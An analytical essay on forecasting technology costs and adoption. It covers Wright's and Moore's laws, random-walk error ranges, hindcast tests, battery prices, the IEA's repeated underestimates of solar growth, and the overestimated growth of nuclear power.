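Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, relates cost to the total number of units made so far:

cost = c × (total units made)^(−b).

Each doubling of the total then lowers the cost by the same percentage, a pattern known as a learning curve. If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling makes a unit about 20% cheaper.

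The two laws are hard to tell apart while total production grows at a steady rate. If it doubles every two years and cost falls by 10% a year, cost falls by 19% with each doubling, and both laws fit the record equally well. Their forecasts differ when growth slows. If the next doubling takes four years, Moore's law predicts a 34% fall in cost, while Wright's law still predicts 19%. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost all of their 62 technologies, which explains why the two laws forecast about equally well. Wright's law has the more plausible mechanism, since people gain experience by making things, but anyone who uses it to forecast a date must first forecast production.

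Neither formula shows how wrong the forecast might be. Farmer and Lafond supplied this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of her error is roughly

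σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes, the bracket equals 20 + 80, so most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated drift. With 33 yearly changes, it equals about 20 + 12.

Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 yearly changes, the natural logarithm of the price had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The error variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, which gives a 95% range from $0.03 to $0.67. But years of faster or slower decline tend to come in runs, which makes large errors more likely. With Farmer and Lafond's allowance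 for this, the range widens to between $0.02 and $1.13, and there is about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Extrapolating the trend with a range that wide is not reckless, because the forecaster still accepts that prices might not fall at all and gives that outcome a probability. The no-change forecaster and the trend forecaster disagree about the middle of the range. A cautious person can express her doubts by widening the range without moving its middle to $0.82.

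### Tests on past data

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what followed. Their records ran from 10 to 39 years and covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The typical error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

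A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the last five yearly changes, to have many forecasts to check. Once they allowed for runs of good and bad years, errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the predicted rate. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. In longer forecasts, costs fell slightly less than the trend implied, which is some reason to damp a trend lightly over a decade or more, but not to halve it.

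These tests probably make trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is, though. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. This is a milder case of selecting by outcome, and here it favours the trend. Nagy and colleagues took whatever data they could find, but a product that failed early seldom leaves a ten-year record, and they note that production rarely fell much in their data. The tests show that improvement tends to persist in technologies that improve over a long period. They are less informative about a technology that has improved for only five years. With solar's figures, five yearly changes would give an estimated fall of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.067, which is too uncertain to rule out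 there being no trend.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, distinguish the vast majority of technologies, whose costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation, from a select group that have become steadily cheaper for decades. They used Wright's law with error ranges to hindcast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolyzers were less accurate, but their ranges were already very wide because the cost record was short and erratic.

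In these hindcasts, Way and colleagues gave the formula the production figures that followed, so they tested whether cost follows production. They did not test whether anyone could have foreseen that production. Farmer co-authored all three of these studies, and the tests draw on overlapping data, so they are less independent than tests from three unrelated studies would be.

Still, the alternatives did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, whereas the cost actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, the average projection implied almost four times the actual cost. Extrapolating the long-run fall of around 10% a year would also have been too cautious, but would have overestimated the cost by less than a factor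 of two. The teams did not mean their projections as forecasts, although policymakers relied on them to estimate the cost of climate policy.

### Experts against formulas

Modellers often ask specialists for a range of future costs, a method called expert elicitation. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared such ranges with forecasts from formulas based on Wright's and Moore's laws. They took six energy technologies for which both kinds of forecast were possible, made the formula forecasts from data available in various past years, and checked both kinds against actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, reports in its summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts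 underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the formulas' central forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies.

But the formulas were too cautious as well. For five of the six technologies, both methods gave central forecasts above the actual cost. Continuing the trend would have reduced the error but not removed it, because progress in these technologies sped up. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the five misses share a cause and are much weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. The forecasts also covered at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that formulas beat experts in general.

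Expert forecasts are not always too cautious. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The elicitation study does show that specialists gave ranges that were too narrow. They could have widened the ranges without knowing whether costs would rise or fall.

Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customising. The researchers then converted the ratings into rates of cost reduction seen in similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method is promising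 but not yet proven, because these were only three technologies, all of them already well known.

Newer work supports Wright's law with qualifications. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (November 2026) checked forecasts of wind turbine costs against data the model had not used. Costs were below the forecasts somewhat more often than expected, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *The structure of technological learning* uses electrolyzers to show that forecasts can differ materially even with the same learning rate, because analysts must still decide whether experience in one country or with one design lowers costs in others. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many cost projections in energy models remain too pessimistic, particularly for solar and batteries.

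### Battery prices

Lithium-ion batteries show how the length of a forecast affects which forecasting rule looks best. The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed battery prices every year since 2010. McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, reports that the average price of a battery pack, adjusted for inflation, fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a drop of 93%, or about 16% a year. McKerracher adds that every year commentators attribute the latest fall to manufacturers cutting their profit margins. Margins did dip slightly in early 2025, but shrinking margins cannot explain a 93% fall over fifteen years.

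In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected battery prices to fall a further 3% in 2026, a heavily damped trend (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025). Prices instead rose by 5% to $117, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. The causes included American tariffs, a new Chinese tax and strong demand for batteries that store power for electricity grids. For 2026, a no-change forecast would have been 5% too low, BloombergNEF's was about 8% too low, and a continuation of the 16% yearly fall would have been 20% too low.

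Over fifteen years the order is reversed. A no-change forecast made in 2010 would have been almost 14 times too high by 2025. A forecast that assumed half the actual yearly fall would have been about $400, nearly four times too high.

The random walk explains why a no-change forecast is hard to beat over one year but easy to beat over ten for a technology whose cost falls as fast as that of batteries. The effect of a steady trend grows in proportion to the number of years, while independent shocks partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster cost declines also have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 for a decline as fast as that of batteries. In one year the trend lowers the logarithm of the price by 0.17, hardly more than a typical shock. In ten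 years the trend lowers it by 1.7, while the accumulated shocks are typically about 0.5.

By the same figures, the price of such a technology should rise in about one year out of eight. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) notes only one earlier rise since the survey began, so prices have risen twice in sixteen years. Yearly changes also vary widely, and Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives a 20% fall for 2024. The rise in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended. Evelina Stoikou, who leads the firm's battery supply research, told Kothari that policy and shifts in demand can move prices in the near term but seldom change the trend over five or ten years. She still expects prices to fall, though more gradually than before.

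### Trends that stopped

Some trends do end, and extrapolating them gives absurd results. The official air speed record rose from 606 miles per hour in 1945 to 2,070 in 1965, or about 6% a year. At that rate it would have passed 80,000 by 2025, more than four times the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The record is still 2,193 miles per hour, set by an American spy plane in 1976.

Growth in processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second, stopped even more abruptly. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, growing by about 45% a year. At that rate, the fastest chip in 2024 would have run at roughly 6,000 gigahertz, but it ran at 6.2. A forecast that halved the growth rate would still have been more than twenty times too high. The no-change forecast of 3.8 gigahertz was by far the closest of the three.

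Aircraft speeds and processor clock speeds stopped rising when engineers ran into physical limits that the trend lines did not show. Faster aircraft faced steeply rising drag, heat and fuel use, and few passengers would pay for the extra speed. Faster clocks produced more heat than a desktop computer could get rid of, so chip makers put several processors on each chip instead. But each trend measured only one trait of one kind of machine, and both computing and air travel kept getting cheaper after these speeds levelled off. A forecast made in 2004 by extending the trend in the cost of a calculation was far more accurate than one made by extending the trend in clock speed. Cost trends seem safer to extend, since engineers who can't make progress in one way can often save money in another, though the costs of most technologies have stayed flat, so such savings are not guaranteed.

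A trend can also slow without stopping. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the number of components on a chip at first doubled every year, then every 18 months, and then every two years. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. A forecaster who halved the growth rate when yearly doubling gave way to doubling every two years would have been right.

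The more likely a trend is to stop, the more damping that risk can justify. Suppose something grows 40% a year, with a fixed chance each year that the growth ends for good. That chance would have to be about 22% to halve the expected logarithmic growth over five years. A trend with a 22% chance of ending each year would have less than a 1% chance of lasting twenty years, so a twenty-year record is evidence that the chance is lower. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people forget the many trends that ended sooner. The chance may also be rising as the trend approaches a physical or commercial limit, in which case the past record understates it.

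If growth has a 5% chance of stopping each year, it continues for the full five years 77% of the time, and sales reach 5.4 times their present level. In the remaining cases, sales end up between 1 and 3.8 times their present level. A forecaster who believes this should give the full trend as the most likely outcome, with roughly a one-in-four chance of something much lower. If she instead halves the growth rate and predicts 2.3 times, her forecast will be far too low if the trend holds, and she hides the risk that growth will stop almost at once.

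## Why official solar projections stayed too low

The International Energy Agency's solar power projections are the best-known case of a forecaster making the same error for years. Many governments and investors plan around the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year for the next two decades or so. Capacity is the most power that the panels can produce at once, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their capacity only in strong sunshine.

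### Projections and outcomes

In 2017 Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the yearly solar additions projected in the agency's Outlooks, starting with the 2002 edition, against the actual figures, according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017). Actual additions climb steeply, while the projections form a series of nearly level lines, each starting higher than the one before. In a comment quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra wrote that every edition had assumed solar "would hardly grow or even contract". Even the 2016 edition, which included a special focus on renewable energy, projected that additions would level off at once and then decline, according to Mother Jones' *In 2002, the IEA Predicted Solar Was Going Nowhere* (2017).

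The same pattern in the 2017 and 2018 editions puzzled the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, he observes that the agency raises its starting point every year to match the latest data but never seems to adjust the trend after the first year.

The table compares projections from several editions with what happened. The 2010 projection comes from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), those from 2015 and 2016 from Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, the 2018 projection from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2025 projection from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The actual averages run from each projection's starting year to the end of 2025. The world had 2,900 GW of solar capacity by then, according to de l'Epine (2026),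 who works on market statistics for the agency's solar research programme.

| Edition | Projected additions (GW a year) | Actual additions (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Under 10 | 99 in 2017 |
| 2015 | 34 on average to 2040 | About 230 on average, 2014–2025 |
| 2016 | 47 on average to 2040 | About 250 on average, 2015–2025 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 by 2035 | About 310 on average, 2018–2025 |
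| 2025 | 540 or 650 on average to 2035, depending on the scenario | 605 in 2025 |

The 2010 edition implied a world total of about 85 GW by the end of 2017, but the actual total was 402 GW. The 2015 edition projected a total of 1,066 GW in 2040, a level the world passed in about 2022. Some projections of annual additions were lower than what the world was already installing. The 2015 edition projected an average of 34 GW a year for the next 25 years, although the world had added almost 50 GW in 2014.

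The agency's flat line for yearly additions is a no-change forecast of sales, so it can be compared with the other simple rules. Farmer and Lafond give an average growth rate of 42.5% a year for solar energy from 1983 to 2013. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2014 had used yearly additions of 50 GW to project the figure for 2025. Continuing the full trend would have given about 2,460 GW, about four times the actual figure. Halving the logarithmic growth rate would have given about 350 GW, which is 42% too low. The no-change forecast of 50 GW would have been too low by a factor of twelve. A forecaster could therefore have assumed much slower growth than the trend and still come much closer than the agency did.

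### Scenarios and forecasts

The agency rejects such comparisons. Its spokesperson Jon Custer told DW that they rest on a misconception, because the Outlook deals with "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". A scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, in this case mainly government policy. Koomey describes the New Policies Scenario, the agency's central case until 2019, as assuming that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. If governments then introduce new subsidies, solar power can exceed the projection without making the scenario wrong.

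Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, traces the term "scenario" to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1960s. Herman Kahn, who worked there, later explained that the researchers chose the word to make the exercise sound less grand. Pielke accepts that scenarios are not predictions, but adds that they must be plausible to be of practical use.

The defence is fair for the early editions. Subsidies paid for most of the solar market at the time, and readers who took the 2010 projection as a forecast of government policy were misusing it. The defence is much weaker for the whole series. Hoekstra, in comments to pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), argues that the projections are still very wrong after allowing for policy. For policy to explain the gap, governments would have had to add large unplanned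 subsidies every year, which they did not.

Koomey finds that the scenario contradicts itself. If policy alone had produced ten years of rapid growth, keeping the same policies should have produced more growth, but the projections showed growth stopping immediately. Flat additions also fit badly with the learning curve for solar panels, whose cost has historically fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of the total made. Starting from 402 GW at the end of 2017, two decades of additions at 100 GW a year would multiply the total by six, or about 2.6 doublings. Costs would then fall by 44 to 52%, yet the scenario assumed that people would buy no more solar power each year.

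The agency also publishes scenarios that assume much stronger climate policy, which are a better test of its defence. In the 2016 edition, the most ambitious scenario that Energi og Klima compares reached 2,108 GW of solar in 2040. The world passed that total in 2024. Researchers at LUT University in Finland compared every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 with later events and summarised the results in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*. The highest solar scenario in the set, the 2022 one for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, had yearly additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, but the industry counted 664 GW in 2025.

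Governments had not adopted the policies those scenarios assumed, and in 2022 the agency still described countries as off track for net zero. A projection that is too low even when it assumes stronger policies than the real ones must have another fault, either in the model or in its other inputs.

### Costs, and why the error fed itself

Overestimated cost is the cause with the most direct evidence, because anyone can compare an assumed price with a market price. The trade magazine PES reported that the Outlook put the average cost of solar electricity in 2012 at 23 to 24 US cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and Europe, and at about 17 cents in China. PES judged these figures to be two to three times market prices. A master's thesis on the agency's model, which the Energi og Klima article draws on, likewise found that the 2014 edition assumed higher costs than buyers paid in the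 following years.

The thesis also explains how such an error could survive from one edition to the next. When solar looks too expensive to compete, the model adds it only where policy requires it. Because less solar is built, the learning curve lowers its cost slowly, and it continues to look too expensive. This happens even if the modellers have the learning rate right. A starting price that is double the true one can therefore distort the projection more than its size suggests, because it also makes later prices fall more slowly.

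The agency changed one such input in 2020, when it revised its assumed cost of borrowing to build wind and solar farms. Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*, reports that this significantly raised the agency's expectations for renewables. Borrowing costs matter a lot for solar because nearly all the spending comes before the first sale of electricity.

Outsiders could not easily check the costs, though. *Clean technology cost projections* covers the Outlooks since 2000, but it found no investment costs for renewable technologies in the 2014 to 2017 editions and had to derive them by dividing projected spending by projected capacity. Nobody outside the agency can say exactly how much of the error in those years came from prices. Prices probably don't explain all of it, because the flat line still appeared in 2018, after years in which the agency could see what solar panels cost.

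Some critics suspect political pressure. Claudia Kemfert of the German Institute for Economic Research told DW that the agency probably had political and economic reasons for leaving out some costs of fossil fuels and nuclear power. Another critic had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". That claim is hearsay and concerns nuclear power, which the agency overestimated. Outdated prices and a learning curve that started too late would have produced low solar projections even without political pressure.

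### Limits in the model and caution about the grid

Koomey suggests that the agency's model may limit how much wind and solar power a grid can take. He had seen such limits in the US government's main energy model, which he and his colleagues examined in 1999. As he recalls, they found three separate limits on wind power, which held it down even when they added a high carbon tax. But the agency's model is not public, and he cannot explain why a limit would take effect in the first year of every scenario.

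The evidence on how the model represented electricity demand is stronger. According to Energi og Klima, until 2016 the model used one yearly demand curve for each region, based on present habits and extended 25 years ahead. This left out the hours and customers for which solar power was already the cheapest choice, such as shops that use most of their electricity in the daytime. The agency added an hourly model in the 2016 edition, but that model favoured renewables because it ignored the cost of power lines, so not all the simplifications were biased against solar. The LUT researchers add in pv magazine that the agency appeared to count only large batteries, leaving out those in homes and cars, and that its projections included little use of surplus solar power to produce fuels.

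Modellers had a real reason for such limits, since solar panels produce nothing at night and each additional panel in a region competes with the others at noon. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* notes that academic and professional forecasts generally predicted that solar growth would slow because of intermittency and storage.

The warning that solar would strain grids was at least a decade early for the world as a whole. The projections showed growth stopping immediately, but in 2014 solar supplied only around 0.2% of the world's primary energy, far too little to strain most grids. Even in 2025 its share of the world's electricity was only a little over 8%, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The warning may now be right for a growing part of the world, because some countries have reached levels where the problem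 is serious. De l'Epine expects solar to exceed 20% of electricity demand in about ten countries in 2026, and she describes curtailment, which means switching off panels whose power the grid can't use, as a key influence on profits.

### Incomplete installation data

The Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency, complained that the 2015 Outlook used old installation figures, ignoring the growth of 2014 and the record already visible for 2015. The starting totals support the complaint. The 2015 edition started from 127 GW, roughly the level at the end of 2013, and the 2016 edition started from the total for 2014.

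Old data can make a projection start too low, but it cannot make the projection flat. Solar additions grew by 25% a year between 2014 and 2025. At that rate, two-year-old figures understate the current market by about a third, whereas the 2016 projection was too low by a factor of five.

Counting methods cause smaller errors. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current for the grid, and developers usually install more panel capacity than inverter capacity. *Clean technology cost projections* gives a typical ratio of 1.1 to 1.5 for large plants, so two counts of the same solar farm can differ by that much depending on which capacity they use. For 2025, the agency counted 605 GW, while the trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW. Many small rooftop systems also never enter official statistics, and in November 2026 the agency devoted an issue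 of its newsletter, IEA's *Energy Snapshot* (2026), to missing solar panels. These counting problems don't come close to explaining a fivefold error, but they make differences of 10% too small to matter when scoring recent projections.

### A test of whether the agency learned

Each of these causes might explain one low projection. It is harder to explain why the agency did not correct for them after ten or fifteen in a row. The economist William Nordhaus devised a test for this kind of failure that requires no knowledge of the model. His *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when it was made.

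Suppose someone forecasts the same quantity every year, say solar additions in 2030, and each time gives the average outcome she expects on the evidence so far. Her next revision can then come only from news that she does not yet have. If she could tell today that she would raise the forecast next year, she should raise it now. Past revisions are among the things she knows, so they should not help anyone predict the next one. In the equation

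next revision = a + b × last revision

both a and b should be zero. If a is above zero, she keeps raising the forecast whatever happened last time, which is a constant bias. If b is above zero, she reacts too slowly. Say that new evidence justifies moving from 100 to 140, and she closes half of the remaining gap each year. She will publish 120, then 130, then 135. Each revision is half the one before, so b is one half, and a reader who noticed the pattern could have reached 140 immediately.

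Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated with earlier ones. Slow reaction is therefore common among professional forecasters. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found a pattern consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes in their published numbers. Much later, Fuhrer, in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, again found that professional forecasters underreact to news. Institutions have an obvious motive for this, since people may question last year's forecast if this year's is twice as high.

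The test is unfair to the Outlook scenarios because they leave out future policies by design. They will rise predictably whenever governments keep adding policies, and this is no sign of inefficiency. But the agency also publishes a yearly report with a five-year outlook for renewables, which it does call a forecast. *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief, compares three editions of this report over the same period, 2022 to 2026. In 2020, the agency forecast 1,092 GW of new renewable capacity for that period. It raised the forecast by 37% to 1,496 GW in 2021, then by 28% to about 1,920 GW in 2022.

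The agency attributed the second rise to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made fossil fuels expensive and led governments to pass new support for renewables. It could not have been expected to foresee this in 2020. Evans links the first rise to the pandemic doing less harm than the agency had feared and to more Chinese projects than expected going ahead without subsidies. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, two rises in a row would happen a quarter of the time, so on their own they prove little.

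Actual additions were higher still. According to pv magazine, the world added 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, 16% more than in 2024. The total for those two years was therefore about 1,490 GW, almost exactly what the agency had forecast in 2021 for all five years. Adding just the solar capacity installed in 2023 takes the total past even the 2022 forecast, without counting anything from 2022 or 2026. Nordhaus's test covers both revisions and final errors, and here they have the same sign.

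As with shrinkage, even an efficient forecaster would have kept raising her forecasts for a technology that people later singled out for its fast growth. A fair test is whether someone could have used the pattern before knowing the result, and in this case people did. In March 2014, *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (de Vos and de Jager, 2014) pointed out that the agency had raised its wind and solar projections every year since 2006 and was still assuming that growth would level off. The agency then raised its projected solar total for 2040 by 32% between the 2015 and 2016 editions. In 2018, pv magazine told its readers to look forward to next year's version of Hoekstra's chart. Predictions of another upward revision kept proving correct for years after critics had publicly described the pattern, and this is the strongest evidence that the agency was failing to learn.

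### How other analysts did

All the modelling teams that Way and colleagues checked also expected solar costs to fall far more slowly than they did. IMAGE, a model that climate researchers use widely, projects less solar than the agency does. *Learning Curves in Prospective Life Cycle Assessment* gives IMAGE's projection for 2050 as 4,644 GW if there is no new climate policy. At the present pace, the world will reach that total around the end of 2028.

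If many teams make the same mistake, politics or carelessness at one agency is less likely to be the cause. But modellers often take their costs or their view of what is reasonable from the agency's publications, and in that case their agreement is little evidence that the cause lies elsewhere. Matching everyone else's projections may even have given teams less reason to look for the error.

Less cautious analysts were not always more accurate. Farmer and Lafond extended solar's growth trend to show what would happen if it continued, and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. In 2025 it supplied about 8% of electricity and a smaller share of total energy, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. The LUT researchers expect yearly solar additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW in the 2030s, but de l'Epine thinks even 1,000 GW is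 out of reach until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

### The projections since 2025

The direction of the revisions has now changed. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reports that in October 2025 the agency cut its forecast of new renewable capacity for 2025 to 2030 by 248 GW, or 5%. Solar made up more than 70% of the reduction. The agency expected 140 GW less solar in the United States than it had a year earlier, mainly because of lost tax credits and tighter rules, and 129 GW less in China. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* gives a much bigger cut, from 5,500 to 4,600 GW, but most of the difference comes from capacity added in 2024, which the older total appears to include and the newer one does not.

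The IEA published *Renewables 2026* in November 2026. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the agency again lowered its forecast for China, where solar installations had fallen by 55%. According to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), the agency expects 3,600 GW of new solar capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2031, the same amount it had forecast a year earlier for 2025 to 2030. Both forecasts average 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world added in 2025.

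In the lower of the two main scenarios in the 2025 Outlook, yearly additions still stall at about the 2024 level, which pv magazine attributes mainly to the growing difficulty of integrating solar power into grids. But actual growth in yearly additions has slowed, from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* reports that SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall 8% to 612 GW in 2026 because of policy changes in China. The consultancy GlobalData also expects a fall in 2026, followed by a recovery from 2027, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

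The error over one or two years has shrunk to almost nothing, but this doesn't show that the method has improved. A projection of flat additions will be right whenever the market pauses, as it has before. IEA's *Renewable capacity growth worldwide stalled in 2018* (2019) records that the world added about 180 GW of renewable capacity in 2018, the same as in 2017. By 2025, annual additions had risen to 800 GW.

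Forecasters have better reasons to expect slower growth now than they had in 2010 or 2018. Solar has a much larger share of electricity, and China alone installed 57% of the world's new capacity in 2025, so one government's policy can stop the global market from growing. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* uses the experience of individual countries to project solar's share of the world's electricity. Its median projection for 2030 is 12.3%, with a 50% chance that the share falls between 10.6 and 15%. Solar generation rose by 600 TWh in 2025, and if it keeps rising by that amount each year while total demand grows by 3% a year, its share in 2030 will be 14 or 15%. That is above the median projection, so by this measure it is no longer pessimistic to assume constant annual additions.

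Critics have not changed their minds. Hannam (2026) describes a new book about the agency's underestimates, published in the same month as the latest cut for China. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), released on November 19, 2026, again includes a Current Policies Scenario. Whether the long-range projections are still too low will only be clear after several more years of installations. If the agency keeps cutting its forecasts each year, it will fail Nordhaus's test in the other direction.

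### Electric car sales

The agency also underestimated sales of electric cars. Its central scenario in 2019 projected that sales would grow from about 2 million in 2018 to 23 million in 2030, or by 23% a year. At that steady rate, sales in 2025 would have been a little over 8 million. Actual sales were more than 20 million, so the projection was too low by a factor of about two and a half, compared with about six for the 2018 solar projection.

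Policy mattered at least as much for electric cars as for solar power, because China and Europe created the market with subsidies, sales quotas and emission limits. Yet the agency projected strong growth in electric car sales from a low base, rather than having them level off in the first year. Its growth rate was too low, as one would expect from a forecaster who damps a trend. The size of the two errors suggests that assuming no growth made the forecasts much less accurate than assuming too little growth did.

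In 2025 the agency also cut its forecast for electric cars' share of American car sales in 2030 to about 20%, less than half its previous figure, after the US government turned against the policies that had supported them.

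## Technologies that fell short of their forecasts

Trusting the growth trend more would have improved forecasts for solar panels and electric cars, but it would have worsened the official forecasts for nuclear power, which were already about ten times too high. Cellulosic ethanol, green hydrogen and self-driving cars also fell far short of what governments or companies expected, and of these only self-driving cars have clearly begun to catch up.

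### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s, nuclear power was growing about as fast as solar power has in the past decade. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* counts 66 power reactors worldwide in 1965 and more than 200 in 1975. Capacity grew by 29% a year over that decade, from 7.1 to 92 GW. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and Goodman and Krymm estimated that nuclear fuel would cost at most a quarter as much as oil per unit of electricity.

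In December 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected world nuclear capacity to reach between 2,450 and 3,950 GW in 2000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought 3,600 GW most likely and 5,300 GW the maximum. The world had only about 360 GW at the end of 2002, according to Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*. For the United States, the AEC expected 850 to 1,400 GW in 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, cite a similar AEC range from 1972 and put actual American capacity in 1994 at 99 GW. American capacity had hardly changed by 2000.

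The table compares the IAEA's figure with what simple rules would have given a forecaster in 1975.

| Forecast for 2000 | World capacity (GW) | Compared with about 360 GW |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92 | Too low by a factor of 4 |
| Half the growth rate | 2,260 | Too high by a factor of 6 |
| IAEA, most likely | 3,600 | Too high by a factor of 10 |
| Full trend | 55,600 | Too high by a factor of about 150 |

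The IAEA's figure implies that growth would slow to about 16% a year, a little over half the earlier rate in logarithmic terms. Roughly the same damping would have worked quite well for solar power after 2014, but here it left the forecast ten times too high. The no-change forecast came closest, although it had done very badly for solar.

The economic case for reactors rested on cheap fuel. Goodman and Krymm estimated that each kilowatt of nuclear capacity would save $70 a year in fuel compared with oil, and that three to four years of savings would cover the largest likely difference in construction cost, or at most about $280 per kilowatt. But American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. After inflation, reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those ordered in the late 1960s. Designs kept changing, regulators added safety requirements,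 especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and high interest rates made delays costly. The first prices were also misleading. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, manufacturers agreed to sell a number of early plants at fixed prices and then ran into large unexpected construction costs.

Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than expected. Before 1973, forecasters commonly assumed that it would keep rising by 7 to 8% a year, or about sixfold in 25 years. American demand roughly doubled between 1975 and 2000. A forecaster who correctly predicted nuclear power's share of the total would therefore still have overestimated its output about threefold. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that energy models of the early 1970s extrapolated from years when cheap oil made efficiency seem unnecessary, and that all the models it compares greatly overestimated US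 energy demand in 2000.

Utilities responded by cancelling plants, including many that the government had already approved. In 1979 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, calculated that American nuclear capacity would reach 152 GW if regulators issued no new construction permits and utilities completed every plant that already had one. Even this deliberately pessimistic figure was about 50% too high. Gielecki and Hewlett note that utilities completed no reactor ordered after 1973.

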